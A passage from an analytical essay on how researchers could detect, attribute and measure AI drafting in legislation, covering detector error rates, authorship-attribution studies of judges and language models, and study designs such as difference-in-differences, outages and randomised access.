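Detectors can improve a lot when they are trained on the kind of text they will check. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular free detectors on Kazakh, and one of them wrongly flagged 81% of the human-written passages. Setting the thresholds on Kazakh human writing brought false positive rates down to about 1% for a group of detectors that need no training, but they then missed much of the machine text. A simple classifier trained on 23 features of Kazakh text, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, did better, catching 79% of the machine text with a false positive rate of 2.2%.

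Bills from before November 2022 would make a good test of false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the equivalent test on university applications and found that both GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. A strict standard would require many old bills. If a detector flagged none of 600 independent bills, we could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was no higher than about 0.5%. The bills should come from the same legislature and cover similar subjects, to avoid the distortion that Wu and Yao found.

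Copying between bills can inflate the detector's measured accuracy. If ten states enacted nearly the same privacy law, and eight versions were in the training data, the detector could recognise the other two without having learned anything about human writing. The investigator should use a text-reuse search to group related bills, then keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. It would also make sense to remove boilerplate and to test the detector separately on legislative findings and on clauses that create duties and penalties.

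Measuring how much machine-written text a detector misses requires bills that are known to contain it, so old bills cannot be used. The investigator could have several drafting assistants write bills from the kind of short request that offices make, and could add mixed cases, such as a human-written bill with one machine-written section.

The texts being compared also have to be at the same stage of drafting. Legislative counsel edit statutes before they are enacted, so a detector trained on enacted statutes and raw chatbot drafts might learn to distinguish edited from unedited text, and then flag any rough draft by a human. To avoid this, the investigator could ask former legislative lawyers to redraft some of the machine-written bills and some human-written drafts under the same manual, without telling them which are which. The detector's performance on these redrafts would best indicate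 how well it works on enacted law. Redrafting would be slow and expensive, but a few hundred sections might be enough to estimate the detection rate roughly.

The investigator could then mix the redrafted machine sections with old human-written ones in known proportions, as Liang and colleagues did with press releases. If the method estimated 3% for a collection with no machine text and 6% for one with 10%, it would be overestimating low shares and underestimating higher ones. A correction based on that test would be more reliable than the 80% assumed in the British example.

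There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on statutes. The nearest evidence comes from other formal documents. Liang and colleagues found a very modest rise in machine-written text in a small sample of patents from late 2024, and Atkinson and O'Bryan mention an informal analysis that found little sign of AI in companies' filings with the US securities regulator. As with the Federal Register, neither finding shows how much machine-written legal prose the methods would miss.

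The Porto Alegre ordinance would be an interesting first test because ChatGPT's draft is public. A detector trained on older Brazilian laws could score the draft, the enacted articles and the rationale. If it flagged the draft and the rationale but not the enacted articles, that would suggest light editing can hide a chatbot's style in a statute. However, one short ordinance isn't enough to estimate the detector's error rate, and the drafting section that edited this one changed far less than legislative counsel often do.

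## Attributing a text to a particular drafter or model

Even a perfect detector would show only that some language model wrote a passage. Anyone who claims that OpenAI's or Anthropic's product shaped a law also has to identify the model. Authorship attribution means inferring from features of a text which person or model wrote it. It works very well on unedited chatbot answers and fairly well on judges' opinions. It works much less well on text that people and models wrote together, and most AI-assisted bills are probably written that way.

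### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under one pen name to win support for the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison gave conflicting accounts of who wrote 12 of them. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded that Madison had very probably written all 12.

The subject of the essays was little help, because both men were writing about the same constitution. Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, such as "upon", "by" and "also", which a writer tends to use at similar rates whatever the subject. Someone who prefers "whilst" to "while" probably does so out of habit, whether the essay is about taxes or the army.

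They then compared how probable the word counts in a disputed essay would be if Hamilton had written it and if Madison had. Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio. In a simplified version of their method, a writer who uses a word λ times on average in texts of a given length has this chance of using it exactly k times:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Suppose a disputed text of 1,000 words contains "upon" once and "also" twice, and only A or B could have written it. The averages in this table are invented.

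| Word | A's average per 1,000 words | B's average per 1,000 words | Count in the text | Chance if A wrote it | Chance if B wrote it | Ratio in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 14.9% | 30.3% | 2.0 |
| also | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.6% | 25.1% | 3.3 |

If the two words vary independently, the ratios multiply to about 6.7. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that B wrote the text is now 87%. But if A usually writes nine in ten texts of this kind, A is still slightly more likely to be the author, at 57%. Longer texts give much stronger evidence. A 2,000-word text with the same rates would give a ratio of 6.7², or about 45.

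The calculation compares only the people on the list. An unlisted writer who averages one "upon" and two "also"s per 1,000 words would fit the text 1.3 times as well as B, but the result would not show this. Mosteller and Wallace could use a closed list because historians had already narrowed the candidates to two. An investigator studying a clause from a recent bill seldom has that advantage.

### Judges and their clerks

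Judicial opinions are a useful test of authorship attribution in legal text, because judges sign most of them and clerks often help to draft them. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions*, counted 63 function words in US Supreme Court opinions from 1991 to 2009. Anthony Kennedy, for example, used "now" more than twice as often as Antonin Scalia and "such" less than half as often. For many pairs of justices, their better method identified which of the two had written an opinion about 90% of the time. It was much less accurate for some pairs, such as William Rehnquist and Clarence Thomas, where it was right on only 61% of Rehnquist's opinions and 66% of Thomas's.

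Their main question was which justices relied most on clerks. They reasoned that if several clerks draft a justice's opinions, word use should vary more from one opinion to the next, and they measured this variation as:

V = [1 / 63(K − 1)] × Σ (c − e)² / e

Here K is the number of opinions, c is how often a word appears in one opinion, and e is how often it would appear at the justice's average rate. V would be about 1 if a justice used every word at a constant rate. It was 4.12 for Kennedy and 3.13 for Scalia, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits Court watchers' belief that Scalia wrote more of his own opinions.

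But a low score could also mean that a justice edits clerks' drafts heavily, or that the clerks imitate the justice's style well. Rosenthal and Yoon therefore call their evidence circumstantial. High scores are ambiguous too. *War and Peace* scored 2.68, higher than any of the ten pairs of other novels they mixed to imitate multiple authorship.

They also tried to pick out a single opinion by one justice from a large set by another, which resembles looking for one AI-drafted bill among bills a legislator wrote. Using opinions by Scalia and Kennedy, they scored about 65 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

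*Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques to Determine Authorship in Unsigned Judicial Opinions* (Li, Azar and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that chose among all nine sitting justices, using several thousand words and short phrases. It correctly identified the author of 95 of 117 signed opinions kept out of training (81%), while guessing would be right about 11% of the time. One useful word was "consequently", since Stephen Breyer wrote 79 of the 99 training opinions that contained it.

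When the system discarded predictions with a probability below 0.43, it was right 90% of the time and left 19% of signed opinions unattributed. Only 13 of the 65 unsigned opinions cleared that threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of the probabilities were low, but they still classified all 65 by the predicted author's ideology and counted 45 as conservative. Most of the predictions behind that count fell below their own threshold. Avraham, Sharan and colleagues have since trained an algorithm on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices (*Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, 2025).

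### Why house style hides the author

A signed opinion gives researchers a fairly reliable authorship label for training. A sponsor's name on a bill is a much weaker label, because several lobbyists and lawyers could have written the bills that one legislator sponsored.

Legislative counsel then remove many of the stylistic habits that attribution depends on. "For one thing" is one of Justice Breyer's most distinctive phrases in judicial opinions, but it would be out of place in a statute. Drafting manuals also commonly prescribe when to use "shall", "must" and "may", so the frequency of these words may reflect the manual more than the drafter.

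House style can even lead an investigator to the wrong person. Suppose that counsel in the earlier example always replace "upon" with "on". The count falls to zero whoever wrote the draft, and the ratio for "upon" becomes e^2.5, or about 12 in favour of B. To avoid this, the investigator could estimate both writers' rates from bills that the same counsel had redrafted. Both rates would then be zero, and the word would provide no evidence either way.

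Results from the Supreme Court suggest that the final editor strongly affects a text's style. When Li and colleagues trained their system only on opinions from other years, which mostly had different clerks, accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%. A justice's style seems largely to persist when the clerks change. In a legislature, the drafting office may have the more lasting style, so attribution could identify the office instead of whoever wrote the first draft.

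The same arithmetic works for policy choices, which survive rewording better. If one tool gives companies 60 days to fix a violation in 40% of its drafts and another does so in 10%, a 60-day period favours the first tool by four to one. But IssueBench found that different companies' models take similar stances, and if their drafting defaults are as similar, most of these ratios will be close to 1.

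### Telling language models apart

Language models have writing habits too. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (*From Text to Source*, 2023) had limited success telling dozens of early open models apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) did much better with five commercial chatbots. Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026) tested what happens when vendors release new versions. The first two scores in this table are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

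| Study | Task | Candidates | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antoun and colleagues | Individual models | 44 | 17.7% | about 2% |
| Antoun and colleagues | Model families | 12 | 37% | about 8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Chatbots' original answers | 5 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers after paraphrasing | 5 | 91.4% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers after translation into Chinese | 5 | 91.8% | 20% |
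| Sun and colleagues | Summaries of the answers | 5 | 58.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sizes of one model | 4 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Ko and colleagues | Versions and subjects seen in training | 5 | 99.7% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues | New subjects | 5 | 98.0% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues | New versions | 5 | 84.3% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues | New versions and new subjects | 5 | 74.3% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues | Human text that models revised and continued | 7 | 41.9% | about 14% |

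The studies used different models and texts, so the table doesn't measure progress over time. Antoun and colleagues had only 800 training texts for each model, compared with 10,000 for Sun and colleagues. Most of their errors confused models from the same family. An investigator who wants to identify a vendor can usually tolerate these errors, because models in a family normally come from one company.

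Much of the difference between models' texts is in word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the remaining words, their classifier still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy. ChatGPT used "certainly" and "such as" more often, while Claude used "according to" and "based on" more often. Formatting alone, such as headings and bold text, gave 73.1% accuracy, but none of that formatting would remain in a bill.

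The results for paraphrasing and translation suggest that a redrafted bill might still be traceable. However, another model, GPT-4o mini, did all the rewriting, and Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten text. A classifier trained on raw answers might do much worse, so an investigator would need redrafted bills from each tool for training as well as testing.

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, resembles Mosteller and Wallace's, but with a language model in place of word counts. They adapt an open model separately to each family's writing, then compare how probable each adapted version makes every word of the disputed text. In its simplest form, family k's score for a word is:

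r = the product, over every other family j, of min(1, pₖ / pⱼ)

Here pₖ is the word's probability under the version adapted to family k. ATLAS averages the scores over the whole text and picks the family with the highest average. The cap at 1 stops a few odd words from deciding the result. Suppose a word has a 10% chance under one family and 0.001% under another. In an ordinary likelihood ratio, that word would favour the first family by 10,000 to 1, outweighing 13 other words that each favoured the second by two to one. With the cap, the first family scores only 1 for the word and the second scores near 0. Capping raised accuracy on new versions by about five points.

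The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to bills. On the same seven small open models, ATLAS was right 99.8% of the time on untouched news articles and 98.8% when each model had rewritten its own articles. Its accuracy fell sharply only when the models had worked on human writing, and all nine rival methods did worse.

Longer texts should be easier to attribute. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) studies how to tell whether a text came from one known model or from some other source, human or machine. It proves that if the two sources are distinguishable, both false positives and misses become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. If the error rate were 10% at 200 words, for example, it might be about 1% at 400 and 0.1% at 600. A bill's length helps in this way only if the same source wrote all of it.

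### How attribution names the wrong company

A new model release can make a good classifier unreliable. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on one version from each model family, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested it on three later versions of each. Accuracy tended to fall further with each release, and the errors were mostly in Claude's direction. On new versions and new subjects, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while recognising more than 92% of Claude's own.

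Since the test had equal numbers of texts from each family, at most 57% of the texts that ATLAS attributed to Claude were written by Claude. The overall accuracy of 74.3% would therefore make an accusation against Anthropic look stronger than it was. A legislature that upgraded to a newer Gemini model could also appear to have switched to Claude.

Leaving a model off the list causes similar errors. When Sun and colleagues left out Grok, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it text from other companies' models. It attributed 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude and 90.6% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT.

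Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, could explain the resemblance. ATLAS identified the source for all six distilled models whose source was public. But the resemblance doesn't prove that MiniMax or DeepSeek used distillation, and Ko and colleagues don't assume that they did.

Adding a "none of these" option can help, but it can fail to reject texts from models that aren't on the list. Ko and colleagues rejected a text if none of the adapted versions predicted it better than the original open model. This test rejected 68% and 75% of the texts from two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families, but at most 0.4% of the texts from each of seven recent models from companies that weren't on the list, including MiniMax and DeepSeek.

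Many specialised products run on another company's model, which also makes attribution harder. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has long used models from OpenAI. A correct attribution to GPT might still not show whether a staffer used ChatGPT or Copilot. It also couldn't show whether a provision came from OpenAI's training or from standing instructions that a legislative software company had added.

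The model's writing may change if the software company trains it further. Sun and colleagues trained base models from Meta and Google on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The researchers' accuracy in telling the two models' text apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

Staff may also use several tools on one bill, such as ChatGPT for a first draft and Claude to tighten it. If an office uses one of five tools, or two of them in sequence, there are 25 possibilities. Attributing each section separately can give noisy results, as Li and colleagues found with the joint dissent in the Supreme Court's 2012 Obamacare case. Two versions of their system agreed on only four of the dissent's nine parts, and one version attributed a part to Breyer, who had not signed it.

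### What a sound attribution needs

An investigator could reduce these errors by testing the method on the legislature in question before using it to name a vendor.

| Condition | How to meet or test it |
|---|---|
| The list includes the likely sources | Find out which tools offices use, and include human drafters and lobbyists |
| Samples match the tool's version and date | Collect drafts from each product during the legislative session, with its standing instructions in place |
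| The passage is long enough | Measure accuracy at several lengths and set a minimum |
| The method can answer "none of these" | Remove each tool from training in turn, and count how often the method wrongly names another |
| The method works on redrafted text | Have former legislative lawyers redraft samples from every tool, then test on bills kept out of training |

The redrafting test, which a human-or-machine detector also needs, would probably be the hardest to pass. For attribution, it requires a reasonable number of bills from each tool. If the method correctly identified 45 of 50 redrafted bills from one tool, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy would be about 79% to 96%. The investigator should report results separately for each vendor, including how often the method wrongly attributes bills to that vendor, because an average can hide errors like those that favoured Claude.

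Atkinson and O'Bryan consider the most important technical improvement to their monitoring of government documents to be reliably identifying the model or model family used. This could help show whether a government uses domestic or foreign models, though any estimate would need correcting for errors that favour one vendor.

### What a vendor is responsible for

A legislature can try to assign responsibility in the bill itself. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a 2023 Massachusetts bill on regulating AI models, which state senator Barry Finegold drafted with ChatGPT's help. One section attributed any errors to the bill's human authors and not to the language model. This is a reasonable rule for ordinary mistakes, since they could have checked the text. But the section doesn't mention the company behind the model, and it wouldn't settle who should be held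 responsible for a bias that the company had deliberately introduced.

If an attribution met all the conditions in the table and pointed to Claude, it would be good evidence that Anthropic's model, or a very similar one, wrote some of the bill's text. It wouldn't show that Anthropic wanted that text in the bill. The model might have picked it up from existing laws, a software company might have asked for it in the standing instructions, or the staffer might have requested it.

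If an audit showed that Claude almost never added the provision in response to neutral requests, it would become more likely that the provision came from the staffer's prompt or another company's instructions. To establish what happened with this bill, an investigator would need records such as the prompt, the product's standing instructions and the vendor's logs. Even those might not show whether anyone at the vendor intended the result. Establishing intent would probably take internal documents or testimony.

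## Estimating whether AI use changed the content of law

Even if logs or testimony proved that a chatbot supplied a clause, the law might have contained the same clause anyway. Nobody can observe the law that would have passed without the tool, so an investigator has to estimate it by comparing laws with different exposure to AI.

### The law without the tool

The effect of a drafting assistant is the difference between the enacted law and the law the same sponsor would have obtained without the assistant. Comparing the enacted law with the sponsor's bare request would overstate the effect, as it would for the Porto Alegre ordinance.

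For a single provision, such as a private right to sue, the average effect is the change in how often it appears in enacted laws. It depends on three factors:

change in frequency = share of laws drafted with AI × shift caused by the tool's default × survival rate

An audit can estimate the shift, which is how much more often the provision appears in the tool's drafts than in the drafts the same sponsors would have had without it. The survival rate applies to the extra clauses the tool's default adds.

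Suppose that sponsors use AI for 15% of laws, that the tool's default makes the provision 20 percentage points more common in those drafts, and that 40% of the extra clauses remain in the enacted laws. The provision then becomes 1.2 percentage points more common across all laws (0.15 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.012). If 30% of laws would have had it without AI, 31.2% now do. These figures are invented, although 15% is close to the share of British ministerial statements in early 2026 in which Suvanto and colleagues flagged at least one paragraph.

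Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer if the factors are related. Imagine that half of all legislatures use AI for 30% of their laws and let 60% of the extra clauses through, while the other half never use it and would let only 20% through. Average use is still 15% and average survival is still 40%, but the true effect is 1.8 points instead of 1.2. The factors could easily be related, since legislatures with few staff have more reason to use AI and less time to check its drafts. The formula also leaves out any bills that an office would never have written without AI.

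### How many laws an investigator would need

A standard formula gives the number of laws needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the provision's baseline frequency and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

With a baseline of 30% and a difference of 1.2 points, the investigator would need about 23,000 laws from before AI and 23,000 from after. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's totals for ALEC bills imply that the 50 states together enact roughly 12,000 laws a year, and a private right to sue would be irrelevant to most of them. Copying between states would further raise the number of laws needed.

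Identifying the AI-drafted laws would make the task much easier. The provision would appear in 38% of them and 30% of the others, a gap of 8 points. About 515 laws in each group would be enough to detect it, or about 545 if the formula uses each group's own frequency. A detector's errors shrink this gap by putting some human-drafted laws in the AI group and some AI-drafted laws in the other.

| Comparison | Expected gap | Laws needed in each group |
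|---|---|---|
| All laws before and after AI | 1.2 points | 23,000 |
| AI-drafted and other laws, identified without error | 8 points | 515 |
| Same, with a detector that catches 80% and wrongly flags 2.35% | 6.6 points | 760 |
| Same, with a detector that catches 30% and wrongly flags 5% | 3.2 points | 3,200 |

The last row may be the most realistic for statutes that lawyers have redrafted, although nobody has measured those rates. Only about 9% of laws would be flagged, and barely half of the flags would be correct. Even if the comparison group included every unflagged law, the investigator would need about 20,000 laws in total, ten times as many as with perfect identification.

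These calculations assume that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's effect. If they are related, the estimate can have the wrong sign, as Denteh and Kédagni show in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022). A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group that adopted something with the change in a group that did not. If the second group includes undetected adopters, the study subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure.

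Suppose AI drafts 60% of bills, and a detector catches half of those with no false positives. About 43% of the unflagged bills are then AI-drafted. If AI makes a provision 2 points more common in the bills the detector catches and 8 points more common in those it misses, the provision rises by 2 points among flagged bills and 3.4 among unflagged ones. A study comparing the two groups would report that AI made the provision 1.4 points *less* common. This could happen if the detector mainly recognised bills where a chatbot wrote the legislative findings, and missed those where lawyers had reworded the chatbot's clauses but kept their substance.

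*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) adds that the flagged and unflagged groups may follow different trends even if true users and non-users do not. Denteh and Kédagni therefore use what is known about the error rates to calculate a range of possible effects. Doing this for bills would first require testing the detector on redrafted text.

### Decker's study of Congress

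Nicholas Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* (2026) appears to be the only study that has looked for such an effect across a whole legislature. Decker used Pangram, the commercial detector that did best on everyday writing, to check the full text of all proposed bills and the entire Congressional Record from the Congresses that began in 2023 and 2025.

In the latest three months, Pangram classified 25% of documents in the Record as AI-generated. Over the whole period, about 3% of floor speeches were largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written congratulations, tributes and commentary that members add to the Record. House members used AI more than senators did, even after Decker accounted for House members being younger and submitting more extensions. AI-written speeches were wordier, tended to use "we" rather than "I" and referred less often to specific bills.

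Decker then had Claude rate the texts from liberal to conservative on economic policy, social policy, spending and the scope of the federal government, and rate their partisanship. Within both parties, AI-written speeches and remarks were more socially progressive. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties, and it remained after Decker controlled for each member's ideology.

Bills showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it came from resolutions, many of which only express an opinion or honour someone. Decker found no such difference in substantive legislation. Members who used AI also did not introduce more bills, once Decker accounted for how many they had introduced before.

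The direction of the speech result fits how models vote when researchers ask them to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 1,221 real votes from Congress and told them to respond as members of the House. Compared with legislators, the models were moderate on partisan issues but liberal on civil rights and social justice.

But Decker suspects that much of the difference reflects the AI companies' house style and staff's choices about when to use AI. Those choices alone can create a large gap. Say a party's members sponsor 100 resolutions for heritage months, which each score 60 out of 100 for social progressiveness, and 100 honouring the police, which each score 40. If staff use AI for 40 of the heritage resolutions and 10 of the police ones, the AI-written resolutions average 56 and the others 48, even if AI changed nothing. Comparing resolutions on the same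 subject would remove this gap, but controlling for the member's ideology would not, because the same member may sponsor both kinds.

Restrictions on the House's version of Microsoft's Copilot may add to the problem. A member of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising legislatures, pointed out in a comment on the study that this version sometimes blocks political output. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it declines requests to criticise a party or politician. Staff may therefore write their most partisan texts themselves or with another chatbot, which would make the texts written with Copilot look moderate.

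Decker also tested whether staff take their AI habits with them when they change jobs. Congress publishes quarterly pay records that name every staffer, so Decker could check whether an office's AI use rose after someone arrived from an office that used it heavily. Decker first reported that it did, then discovered that the analysis had not accounted for the general growth in AI use over time. The corrected analysis found no evidence that staff bring their habits with them, although the post's introduction still contains the original claim. If they did, researchers could have used job changes to study offices whose AI use rose for reasons unrelated to their bills.

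Decker concludes that there is so far no need to worry that AI is influencing legislation. The finding on substantive bills is useful evidence against a large ideological shift, but it can't rule out changes in discretionary provisions, because Claude scored the ideology of whole texts. If adding a private right to sue moved a bill's score by 5% of the gap between the parties, and a tool added that right to an extra 20% of its drafts, the average score would move by 1% of the gap, one thirtieth of the difference in speeches. Other defaults, such as a 60-day period to fix violations, may not register as liberal or conservative.

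The comparison group is also a problem because legislative counsel redraft many bills before members introduce them, so some of the bills that Pangram classified as human-written probably began as chatbot drafts. Atkinson and O'Bryan found almost no AI writing in the Federal Register with the same detector, so it is unclear how well the detector works on legal prose. Decker studied bills as introduced, so a null result is weak evidence about amendments, which members often write in a hurry and which can become law without appearing in an introduced bill.

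### When a language model scores the ideology

Having one AI model judge another's politics is cheap; Decker's scoring cost about $30. The scores correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of legislators' ideology based on their votes, and usually matched the speaker's party. These results suggest that the scores are generally accurate, but comparisons based on them could still be biased.

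Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan explain why in *Large Language Models* (2024). The estimated difference between AI-written and human-written texts equals the true difference plus the difference in the scorer's average error on the two groups:

estimated difference = true difference + (average error on AI texts − average error on human texts)

If Claude rated every text 5 points too progressive, the errors would cancel. But if it rated AI-written texts 5 points too progressive and human-written ones only 2, it would add 3 points to the estimated effect. It might do this because it associates inclusive or polite phrasing with the left, or because it reads its own style differently from a person's. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point about errors that differ between a treatment group and a control group, and notes that the result also depends on which model does the scoring.

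Ludwig and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress. They had four OpenAI models label the bills' policy topics, using several prompts with each model, and then measured how the topics related to facts about the sponsor, such as party. The estimates varied substantially with the model and prompt, so someone who tried enough combinations could probably find one that gave the answer they wanted.

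Their solution is to have people label a small random sample, estimate the model's bias from it, and subtract that bias from the result. In simulations with 5,000 bills, human labels for 250 were enough to remove the bias reliably, and 125 gave similar results. Combining the model's labels with the human ones also gave a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

An investigator could select flagged bills, which are rare, for expert labelling at a higher rate than unflagged ones. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents a correction that works with such a sample as long as the investigator knows each document's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the correction as valid even when the model's labels are arbitrarily biased.

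Ideology is harder to label than policy topic, and style could influence human experts too. The investigator could test the scorer by having a chatbot rephrase old human-written bills without changing what they do. If the rephrased versions scored as more progressive, the scorer would be measuring style. For discretionary provisions, it is simpler to record whether the clause is there than to score its ideology.

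### Better comparisons

A convincing study needs AI use to differ between bills for a reason unrelated to their content. It also needs a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where the tool can't have had an effect. If that test still finds an effect, something other than the tool is producing it.

| Comparison | Main threat | Placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Same sponsor before and after adopting AI | The office changed in some other way at the same time | Pretend that adoption happened a year earlier |
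| Chambers that approve different tools | The chambers diverge for other reasons, or staff use unapproved tools | Test provisions on which the tools have the same default |
| Bills before and after a model update | Another event changed the bills around the same date | Test provisions whose default did not change |
| Amendments written during an outage and at other times | Staff wait or switch to another chatbot | Use outages that began after the filing deadline |
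| Randomised access in a drafting office | Lawyers without access copy clauses from colleagues who have it | Compare the two groups' drafts from before the experiment |

#### Before and after adoption

Comparing each sponsor's bills over time removes the effect of lasting differences between sponsors, such as party. In a hypothetical example, the share of bills containing a provision rises from 30% to 37% among sponsors who adopt AI, and from 31% to 34% among those who don't. The difference-in-differences estimate is the 7-point rise minus the 3-point rise, or 4 points. But if many adopters had just hired new legislative directors, those directors could be responsible for both the AI use and the provision.

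The closest precedent is a study of online political discussion. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum. They compared what the same users wrote in the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, using the same months a year earlier as a control. Liberal users' comments became more liberal, and conservative users' comments became more conservative. Each shift was about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

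A study that pooled the two groups could have found no effect. The same could happen with bills if a tool reinforces each sponsor's views, so an investigator should report results separately by party.

Wang and colleagues ran placebo tests with release dates three weeks, six months and a year too early, and none showed the same polarisation. In the six-month test, however, the less active authors, who drove the main result, moved in the opposite direction, when ideally they would not have moved. Nobody knows which authors used ChatGPT. For part of their analysis, Wang and colleagues treated the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, a cut-off that would select 30% whatever the true share.

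An investigator could get some adoption dates for Congress from the House's Copilot rollout. The House bought 6,000 licences, let offices sign up from January 2026, and had about half in use by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But some offices were already using other tools. The newspaper quotes a former senior House staffer whose office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, and describes an aide who works from a personal Claude account.

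Spending records can reveal some AI subscriptions, but they miss personal accounts, and centrally bought licences may not appear under the office that uses them. POPVOX scanned a sample of Senate spending up to March 2026 and found no payments that named OpenAI, Anthropic or Copilot. It cautions that this doesn't show that the Senate isn't using AI.

#### Different tools in the two chambers

Individual offices did not choose the differences in AI access between the House and Senate, which makes the two chambers useful to compare. In a June 2026 American Enterprise Institute interview, *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation said that both chambers had approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, but only the House had approved Claude. Roll Call (2026) lists the same tools and reports that the Senate was assessing about 40 more. In September, *As Congress confronts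 AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices could use chatbots but were still not authorised to use more advanced tools.

An investigator could measure how the gap between House and Senate bills changed after the House approved Claude. This would estimate the effect of adding Claude to the other chatbots, not the effect of AI in general. The comparison could work only for provisions on which Claude's default differs from its competitors', and IssueBench suggests there may be few of these.

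The expected difference would also be small. If Claude included a provision 20 percentage points more often than the other tools, and staff used it for 10% of House bills and, unofficially, 2% of Senate bills, the gap between the chambers would be 1.6 points before any review. Detecting that would take nearly 13,000 bills from each chamber, more than members of both chambers together usually introduce in a two-year Congress. Many bills also have a companion in the other chamber with nearly the same text, so a clause that Claude wrote in a House office could appear in a Senate bill.

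The dates are uncertain too. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* quotes Wilson saying that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. It also reports that the Senate had allowed ChatGPT and two other chatbots since 2023 for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, so AI use there began before the Senate's March 2026 approvals.

A cleaner comparison would be possible if a legislature were forced to stop using a drafting tool. An investigator could then check whether the tool's distinctive defaults disappeared from the legislature's later bills. The State Department, which doesn't write statutes, had to make such a change in March 2026, when it stopped using Claude on President Trump's orders, according to TechRadar.

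#### Updates and outages

Model updates happen on known dates, and no legislator controls them. If an audit found that a new version's drafts gave companies 30 days to fix violations where the old version's gave 60, then after the release, the period in bills should start to move towards 30 days. A match would be more convincing if the update made some provisions more common and others less common, because few other events would shift all of them in the predicted directions. The change would be gradual, since bills can take months to draft and some offices keep using the old version.

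Outages can provide similar evidence. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, argues that a sudden loss of access gives a better estimate of a tool's effect than adoption does, because people who choose to adopt the tool may differ from others in skill or motivation. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used interruptions listed on OpenAI's status page to study how ChatGPT affects learning. It measured how long ChatGPT was down while a student worked on each question.

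The outage serves as an instrument, meaning that it changes AI use and affects the outcome only through that change. In the earlier example, AI drafts 15% of laws and a provision appears in 31.2% of them. Suppose an outage cut AI use to 5% and the provision's frequency to 30.4%. Dividing the 0.8-point fall in frequency by the 10-point fall in AI use gives 0.08, which correctly implies that AI drafting raises the probability that a law contains the provision by 8 percentage points.

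A chatbot outage of a few hours is too short to matter to a bill, which takes much longer to draft, but it might affect an amendment. Offices presumably write many of their amendments to the annual defence bill close to the filing deadline, so an outage on the last day could prevent some of them from using their usual chatbot. A major failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026). But an investigator would need several outages that coincided with deadlines, and hundreds of amendments in which the same provision could appear.

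#### Randomised access

A drafting office could give a random half of its lawyers access to a tool and compare their drafts with those of the other half. If everyone with access used the tool, low adoption would not dilute the effect, and detecting a 20-point shift would take fewer than 100 drafts in each group.

Drafts by the same lawyer tend to resemble each other, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of drafts per lawyer and ρ is the correlation between them. For 20 drafts and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The House's Office of the Legislative Counsel had 78 attorneys in 2025, according to The Next Web. If they were split into two groups of 39 and each wrote 20 drafts, the 780 drafts per group would provide as much information as about 400 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a shift of about 9 percentage points if the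 provision could appear in every draft.

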